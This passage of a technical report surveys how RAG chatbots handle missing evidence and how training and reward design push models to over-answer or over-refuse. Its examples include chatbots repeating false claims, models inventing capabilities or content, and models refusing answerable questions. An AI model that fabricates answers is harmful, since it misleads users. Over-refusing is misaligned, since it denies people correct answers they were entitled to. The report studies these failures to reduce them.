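### Chatbots with web search

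NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports a larger but less controlled test of deployed products. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asked ten leading chatbots about false claims in the news in August 2024 and again in August 2025, by which time the chatbots had adopted web search.

| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
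| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Rebutted the claim | 51% | 65% |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the other two. NewsGuard describes the change as a trade-off in which the chatbots became more willing to answer and therefore more likely to repeat falsehoods. The chatbots also rebutted more claims.

The table allows a rough estimate of how much of the increase came from chatbots declining fewer questions. In 2024, 18 of every 69 answers, or 26%, repeated the false claim. Had the chatbots answered every question with that error rate, the share of false responses would have risen from 18% to 26%. Answering more questions would therefore explain about 8 of the 17 points, and less accurate answers the remaining 9. This assumes that the questions the chatbots used to decline were no harder than the others.

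The comparison depends on the choice of month. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims 20% of the time and declined to answer 5% of the time. Together, these failures made up 25% of responses in July, down from 40% in June. If the comparison had ended one month earlier, in July, it would have found hardly any increase in false claims since August 2024.

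Some chatbots don't fit the explanation either. Euronews (2025) reports that Perplexity's rate of false claims rose from zero to 46%, although Perplexity was already a search product in 2024. Mistral's rate was 37% in both years.

NewsGuard's tests also differ from the bank's problem because they involve claims that unreliable websites promote. A chatbot that repeats such a claim may have found a page that fully supports it. The passage is then sufficient but false, and even a perfect answerability detector would classify the question as answerable. The figures support the idea that search can make chatbots decline less often, but they are weak evidence that missing information causes their errors.

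*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), from the US broadcaster NPR, reports better results from a later test. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions about false Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims. On average, the chatbots rebutted the claims about three quarters of the time. When researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six corrected the premise. The questions differed from NewsGuard's earlier ones, so the results don't establish an improvement over 2025.

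The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than the chatbots. NPR also cites research from Washington University in St. Louis that found the cited sources didn't support about one in nine factual claims in Google's summaries. Only a small fraction of the unsupported claims were fabrications, and the others lacked citations. Google responded that the summaries sometimes combine several pages. An unsupported claim may therefore have a source that the reader can't see.

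Political scientist Morgan Wack told NPR that AI tools present inaccurate information more often when reliable sources are scarce and questionable ones are plentiful. Search then returns a lot of text on the subject but little good evidence, which is closer to the bank's case.

NPR also found a case where a chatbot acknowledged that its evidence was weak, but only late in its answer. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France, Meta AI attributed the claim to a French magazine that had never published it. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

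### Current frontier models

Most evidence on the strongest models of 2026 concerns forms of missing knowledge other than insufficient retrieved evidence. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first for factual accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of what models can recall, but only 15th on a measure of how often models give a wrong answer instead of declining or admitting ignorance. Knowing more therefore doesn't ensure that a model recognizes what it doesn't know. The ranking may be different when models have passages to read instead of relying on recall.

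Anthropic has also tested models with missing inputs. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes two sets of 500 prompts. One set asked for tasks that required unavailable tools, such as reading a file. The other referred to missing attachments or contained unfilled blanks. On one of the sets, the model avoided hallucination in 84.8% of cases and invented a capability or content in the other 76. Anthropic reports that a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, "markedly improved" on hallucination over Sonnet 4.6.

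A missing attachment is more like the empty passage lists in MTRAG than the bank's five related pages.

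## Training models to abstain without refusing too much

Detectors and thresholds control an answering model from outside. Developers can also train the model itself to abstain, but getting it to abstain on the right questions is hard.

Models that wrongly refuse less often tend to answer more often when they should refuse. Muhamed and colleagues found a correlation of −0.78 between these two error rates in RefusalBench, their test with flawed passages. For the single-document version, they started with 100 questions that all the leading models in the study answered correctly. They then used language models to alter the questions or passages, with 176 strategies at three strengths. Models should still answer after the mildest changes and refuse after the others. An expert who checked 180 of the 1,600 resulting tests accepted 93.1%.

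In this design, GPT-4o refused more than 60% of the answerable questions. Those questions all had a mild defect, and GPT-4o had answered the unaltered versions correctly, so the figure shows that small flaws easily led it to refuse. It doesn't mean that GPT-4o would withhold the bank's 2% fee when the price list states it clearly.

### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example answers. To teach abstention, a developer replaces some answers with "I don't know". Joren and colleagues tried this with Mistral 7B, using 2,000 questions with retrieved passages from each of two datasets. They compared models trained on three versions of the data with the original model.

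| Training data | MuSiQue: correct / abstained / wrong | HotpotQA: correct / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28.8% / 11.8% / 59.4% | 46.6% / 9.2% / 44.2% |
| Original answers only | 31.4% / 0% / 68.6% | 43.4% / 0% / 56.6% |
| "I don't know" for a random 20% | 23.0% / 1.2% / 75.8% | 41.6% / 0.8% / 57.6% |
| "I don't know" for 20%, all with insufficient passages | 23.0% / 2.2% / 74.8% | 41.2% / 2.0% / 56.8% |

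Training on examples with the answer "I don't know" made the model abstain less than it had before any training, and it also gave fewer correct answers. The training setup may explain this. Only about 44% of the questions in the HotpotQA set that Joren and colleagues drew on had sufficient passages, so about 1,120 of the 2,000 training examples would have had insufficient ones. The researchers changed the answer to "I don't know" in 400 of these, which left about 720 that taught the model to answer without enough evidence. They also kept the checkpoint with the most correct answers, which favors models that rarely abstain.

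Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, fine-tuned models on more balanced data, in which half of the examples had insufficient passages and called for abstention. On QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, Qwen3 4B's correct abstentions rose from 42.2% to 67.3%, but its correct answers to answerable questions fell from 78.8% to 62.3%. On HotpotQA, both figures fell. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the model memorized the form of the replies because the examples included no reasoning about the evidence.

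Adding more refusals to the training data doesn't reliably help either. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search Wikipedia and answer multi-step questions. When refusals made up 10%, 20% and 30% of its training examples, the model refused 10.9%, 13.1% and 10.7% of the test questions.

### Preference training: Trust-Align

Preference training shows a model two replies to the same prompt and teaches it to favor one. Song, Sim and colleagues (2024) used it in the Trust-Align method, described in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*. For the bank, the pairs could look like this.

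| Question | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit abroad, not in the passages | "I could not find an answer in the search results." | "The daily limit is €500." |
| Fee abroad, in the price list | "The fee is 2%", with a citation | "I could not find an answer in the search results." |

The second pair matters as much as the first, because it teaches the model that refusing can be wrong.

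Song and colleagues collected about 10,000 questions and combined them with relevant and irrelevant documents to make about 70,000 prompts. For answerable prompts, GPT-4 wrote the preferred reply from known correct claims and their sources. The rejected replies were mistakes made by a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, which made errors on 40,985 prompts. It answered 13,067 that it should have refused and refused 8,786 that it could have answered. Its other errors were inaccurate claims and poor citations. The researchers kept the most serious half of the errors, leaving 19,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

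They trained models on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

−log σ( β · [ log (π(r⁺) / π₀(r⁺)) − log (π(r⁻) / π₀(r⁻)) ] ).

Here *r⁺* is the preferred reply and *r⁻* is the rejected one, while π is a reply's probability under the model being trained and π₀ is its probability under the starting model. The function σ(*x*) is 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)), and the constant β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

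To measure the result, Song and colleagues define a Trust-Score, which is the average of three F1 scores, one each for refusals, correct claims and citations. The refusal score is the average of two F1 scores, one for refusing unanswerable questions and one for answering answerable ones, so a model can't get a high refusal score by always answering or always refusing. For example, suppose a model answers all 948 questions in the ASQA dataset, of which 610 are answerable. Its F1 is 2 × 610 / (948 + 610) = 0.78 for answering and 0 for refusing, so its refusal score is 0.39.

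The table compares Trust-Align training on Llama 3 8B with FRONT, an earlier method that trains models to cite evidence. The figures in the last column are calculated as if every question the Trust-Align model answered was answerable, so the true share could be higher but not lower.

| Dataset | Answerable | Answered after FRONT | Answered after Trust-Align | Answerable questions refused after Trust-Align |
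|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 64% | 99% | 56% | At least 12% |
| QAMPARI | 30% | 100% | 22% | At least 24% |
| ELI5 | 21% | 99.5% | 16% | At least 25% |
| ExpertQA (not used in training) | About 31% | 99% | 16% | At least 48% |

Trust-Align greatly reduced over-answering but made the model too cautious, especially on the dataset it had not trained on. Zhao and colleagues found an even stronger bias toward abstaining when they tested a released 8-billion-parameter Trust-Align model on QASPER. It abstained on 97.6% of unanswerable questions but correctly answered only 9.7% of answerable ones. The exact figures may be unfair to Trust-Align, because Zhao and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method and had adapted the prompts, but Song and colleagues' own results also show too much caution.

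Without the refusal examples, the trained Llama 3 8B answered every ASQA question. The preference objective, DPO, seems to have mattered less for abstention. Supervised fine-tuning on the same material gave Llama 3 8B slightly higher refusal scores than DPO on all three main datasets, and DPO's main advantage was better citations. Supervised fine-tuning also lowered the answer rate of GPT-4o, a much larger model, on ExpertQA from 66% to 37%, close to the share of questions that were answerable.

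General preference training, which doesn't target abstention, may help too. Muhamed and colleagues found that the DPO versions of OLMo 2 refused for the right reason more often than the supervised versions at every size, but even the largest DPO version did so in only 19.3% of the cases that called for refusal.

### How rewards can produce extreme behavior

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own replies, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can easily reward the wrong behavior. Suppose a model gets 100 questions, 60 of them with sufficient passages, and would correctly answer 45 of those 60 and guess 5 of the other 40 correctly. The table gives the total reward for three ways of behaving.

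| Reward scheme | Always answer | Always refuse | Refuse only the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct 1, wrong 0, refusal 0 | **50** | 0 | 45 |
| Correct 1, wrong −4, refusal 0 | −150 | **0** | −15 |
| Correct 1, wrong −1, refusal 0 | 0 | 0 | **30** |
| Correct answer from sufficient passages 1, refusal when passages are insufficient 1, anything else 0 | 45 | 40 | **85** |

The first scheme trains the model never to refuse, and the second trains it to refuse every time. The third rewards the right behavior, but only if the model can already tell the two groups of questions apart. Until then, always answering and always refusing earn the same reward. The last scheme has the widest margin because it checks each refusal against the passages, which requires labels for whether the passages are sufficient.

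Zhang and colleagues observed both extremes in real training. They gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed reward for refusing. The model refused 1.7% of questions when the reward for refusing was 0, and 99.9% when it was 0.05.

The training algorithm helps explain why such a small reward had such a large effect. The model writes a group of replies to the same question, and each reply's advantage is

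advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely. Early on, the model may give no correct answers. If four of its eight replies are wrong and four are refusals worth 0.05, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.025. Each refusal then has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer −1, the same as if a refusal were worth 0.8. If one of the wrong answers were correct instead, it would have an advantage of about +2.6 and each refusal about −0.3. The model must therefore find some correct answers before it learns to refuse too much.

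*KARL* (2026) reports a similar collapse with factual questions and rewards of +1, 0 and −1. Once every reply in a group is a refusal, the rewards are identical and the model stops learning from them. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) notes the opposite problem in reasoning tasks, where a model may refuse too rarely to learn that refusing is better than being wrong. For each failed attempt, the method therefore adds a copy that ends in a refusal and has a higher reward.

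### A different refusal reward for each question

Zhang and colleagues avoided the collapse by first training the model on 5,000 examples of successful searching. They also made the refusal reward depend on the question. If an earlier version of the model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, the basic reward for refusing it is

1 − *p*^γ,

where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.2, refusing earns 0.37 on a question the model gets right one time in ten, and 0.13 on one it gets right half the time. Refusing therefore pays on the first question but not on the second. A further adjustment lowers the reward when the model refuses more than expected across a batch of questions and raises it when the model refuses less.

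These are the results for 100 questions, averaged over three multi-step datasets.

| Reward for refusing | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 1 | 44 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 49 | 24 | 27 |
| Fixed at 0.8 | 43 | 44 | 13 |
| Set for each question, γ = 0.2 | 53 | 19 | 28 |

Setting the reward separately for each question lost two correct answers and avoided 16 wrong ones. The fixed reward of 0.2 avoided about as many wrong answers but lost four more correct ones. The experiment used one model with 7 billion parameters, so the results may differ for larger models.

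Adding unanswerable questions to the training data had unpredictable effects. When these questions made up 30% of the data, the model without the search training refused 52.2% of test questions, while the model with it refused 1.8%.

The method trains a model to recognize questions it is likely to get wrong, which is a different skill from judging the passages. Zhang and colleagues warn that this training could make models refuse questions about minority cultures and less common languages more often, because models generally do worse on those topics.

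### GRACE: rewards for evidence and abstention

GRACE is closer to what a bank needs, because its reward depends on whether the passages contain the required evidence. Zhao and colleagues built examples from questions with known supporting passages. For each question, they used five retrieval methods to produce different sets of passages, ranging from a method that always found the right passages to one that chose at random. They made sure the supporting passages were present in half of the examples and replaced them in the other half with passages that didn't support the answer. Because the retrieval methods varied so much, the model had to learn from both obvious and subtle gaps.

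The model must reply in one of two formats. If it judges the passages sufficient, it quotes the evidence and answers. Otherwise, it marks its reply as coming from its own knowledge and may still offer an answer. The reward has several stages.

| Reply | Reward |
|---|---|
| Doesn't follow either format | 0 |
| Valid format, but wrong judgment of the passages | 0.5 |
| Correctly marks the passages as insufficient | 1.5 |
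| Correctly treats the passages as sufficient | 1.5 + content score |

The content score measures how closely the quoted evidence and the answer match the reference versions. Since half of the examples have insufficient passages, a model that always abstains averages 1.0, and one that always answers averages 1.0 plus half of its average content score. A model that judges every case correctly scores higher than both, with 1.5 plus the same half.

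The table compares the trained models with the original ones, which had three worked examples in their prompts.

| Model and dataset | Correct answers to answerable questions | Abstentions on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, QASPER | 78.8% → 74.3% | 42.2% → 74.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, HotpotQA | 89.5% → 91.6% | 60.8% → 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, QASPER | 70.6% → 70.1% | 30.7% → 74.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 27.4% → 88.9% | 89.2% → 44.6% |

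On QASPER, Qwen gained about 82 correct abstentions and lost about 55 correct answers, while Llama gained even more abstentions and lost almost no correct answers. On HotpotQA, Llama went from refusing too much to answering too much, although its overall accuracy improved.

In the same tests, by contrast, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with ARENA, a reinforcement learning method whose reward doesn't cover missing evidence, abstained on none of the unanswerable HotpotQA questions. It correctly answered 87.8% of the answerable ones.

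GRACE's results depend partly on how it constructs its examples. With simpler examples, which contained either only supporting passages or only unrelated ones, Qwen's abstention rate on unanswerable HotpotQA questions fell from 66.2% to 59.8%, and the evidence it quoted matched the reference much less closely. However, GRACE needs annotations of the exact supporting text, which many companies don't have.

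*Abstain-R1* (2026) uses supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model to explain its refusals. The model first refuses, then asks a clarifying question or names the missing information.

### What reasoning training did to abstention

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers often train them with rewards for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, similar to the first scheme in the table of 100 questions. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested how this training affects abstention by running 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question was how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, with the dog's weight left out.

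They also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models from which developers had made them. Reasoning training reduced abstention on unanswerable questions by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. The reasoning models often made up the missing information. When one of them, s1.1, could reason for longer, it answered more questions correctly, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

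Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, whose developers published a version after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training improved abstention on most kinds of question. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers then reduced it. On questions whose context lacked necessary details, the case most like the bank's, even supervised fine-tuning made abstention worse. The researchers suggest that the training data contained too few such examples.

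The models' reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally detect that a problem has no solution but fail to abstain. In AbstentionBench, describing when to abstain in the prompt helped both reasoning and ordinary models.

Evidence on later models is less direct. Letting Claude 4 Sonnet think for up to 4,096 tokens improved its refusals by less than one percentage point in Muhamed and colleagues' tests, and more reasoning didn't help o4-mini abstain in the over-searching experiments described earlier. But OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, which also reason before answering, often abstained in MTRAG-UN when they had no passages. GRACE also improved abstention in most of its tests by training models that reason about the evidence. So reasoning doesn't seem to prevent abstention,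 and the more likely problem is training that rewards only correct answers.

### The costs of over-refusal

An unnecessary refusal denies the user a correct answer that was in the passages, even though the chatbot says nothing false. If the Trust-Align model that Zhao and colleagues tested did as badly on answerable questions from 100 customers as it did on QASPER, only about ten customers would get a correct answer.

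Customers who get no answer may also turn to worse sources. Someone about to travel might ask a general-purpose assistant about the bank's withdrawal limit and get another bank's figure, or rely on an old forum post. The bank would record a safe refusal even though the customer ended up with the wrong limit.

A third drawback is that a stock phrase hides the reason for the refusal. Muhamed and colleagues found that models tended to use "missing information" as a catch-all, which accounted for 25% of all their responses in the single-document tests. Models often gave this reason when the real problem was an ambiguity or the wrong level of detail. "I do not have that information" could mean that the bank has no such page, that the search missed it or that the question was unclear. The customer doesn't know whether to rephrase the question or call the bank. Unless the system records the reason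 for each refusal, the bank's staff can't tell whether to write a new page or fix the search.

### Passages only, or labeled answers from memory

How much a model should abstain also depends on whether it may answer from parametric knowledge. Trust-Align requires every claim to come from the documents. Song and colleagues acknowledge that in many applications a model is expected to use its own knowledge as well. GRACE allows this if the model states that the passages were insufficient.

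The strict rule makes most sense in medicine, law and banking. A wrong dose, filing deadline or withdrawal limit can cause serious harm, and the user often can't check it. These facts also vary between patients, jurisdictions and companies, so what a model learned in training may apply to a different case.

The case for labeled answers is that models often know the missing fact, which explains many of their correct answers when the passages are insufficient. But the models in Joren and colleagues' study were right much less often on 52 questions whose passages people had judged insufficient than on the other questions with insufficient passages.

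| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 8 | 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 19 | 28 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 21 | 26 |

The researchers chose difficult questions that depended on context, much like a question about one bank's limit. Most of Claude's and Gemini's answers were wrong, and adding a label would not have corrected them.

GRACE doesn't show whether a model's answers from memory are reliable enough to give, even with a warning. Its training reward doesn't depend on whether these answers are correct, and its tests count them as successes if they include the warning. The warning also has to be hard to miss, because people in the experiments described earlier didn't lose confidence in a reply when its source was missing or invalid.

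A company could apply different rules to different questions. The bank's chatbot might explain from memory what a currency conversion fee is, clearly labeling the explanation as not drawn from a bank document, but take every fee and limit from one.

### Training compared with an external detector

An external detector is easier to adjust because the bank can change its threshold without changing the model. Joren and colleagues cite this flexibility as a reason to control abstention separately from the model's answers. A medical service, for example, may need strict accuracy, while a creative tool should answer almost everything. Zhang and colleagues' courage factor also adjusts how cautious the model is, but changing it requires another training run.

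A detector also doesn't change the answers it allows, whereas training can affect every reply. Joren and colleagues' fine-tuning reduced Mistral's correct answers on MuSiQue from 28.8% to 23.0%. But training does not always reduce accuracy. Qwen3 4B scored 66.0% on part of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, before GRACE training and 66.1% or 67.6% afterwards, depending on the training data.

Both approaches work less well on new collections. When Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen3 4B on HotpotQA after GRACE training on the other dataset, almost all of the benefit had disappeared. With their main retriever, the model abstained on 59.3% of unanswerable questions, compared with 66.2% after training on HotpotQA and 60.8% with no training. Its overall accuracy was 78.0%, compared with 77.8% for the untrained model. Resetting a detector's threshold for new data, however, takes far less work than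 building new training examples and retraining the model.

Training a model to abstain avoids running a second one for each question. It can also teach behavior that a yes-or-no detector can't produce, such as giving the Classic card's insurance terms while pointing out that the Gold card's are missing. But a bank that uses a closed model may be unable to train it, and would have to repeat any training whenever it switched models.

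For most companies, it makes sense to start with a clear prompt and a detector tested on their own questions. Training is worth considering if the model still answers despite gaps in the evidence or gives poor partial answers, provided the company has enough labeled examples of both sufficient and insufficient passages. The company can keep using the detector after training.
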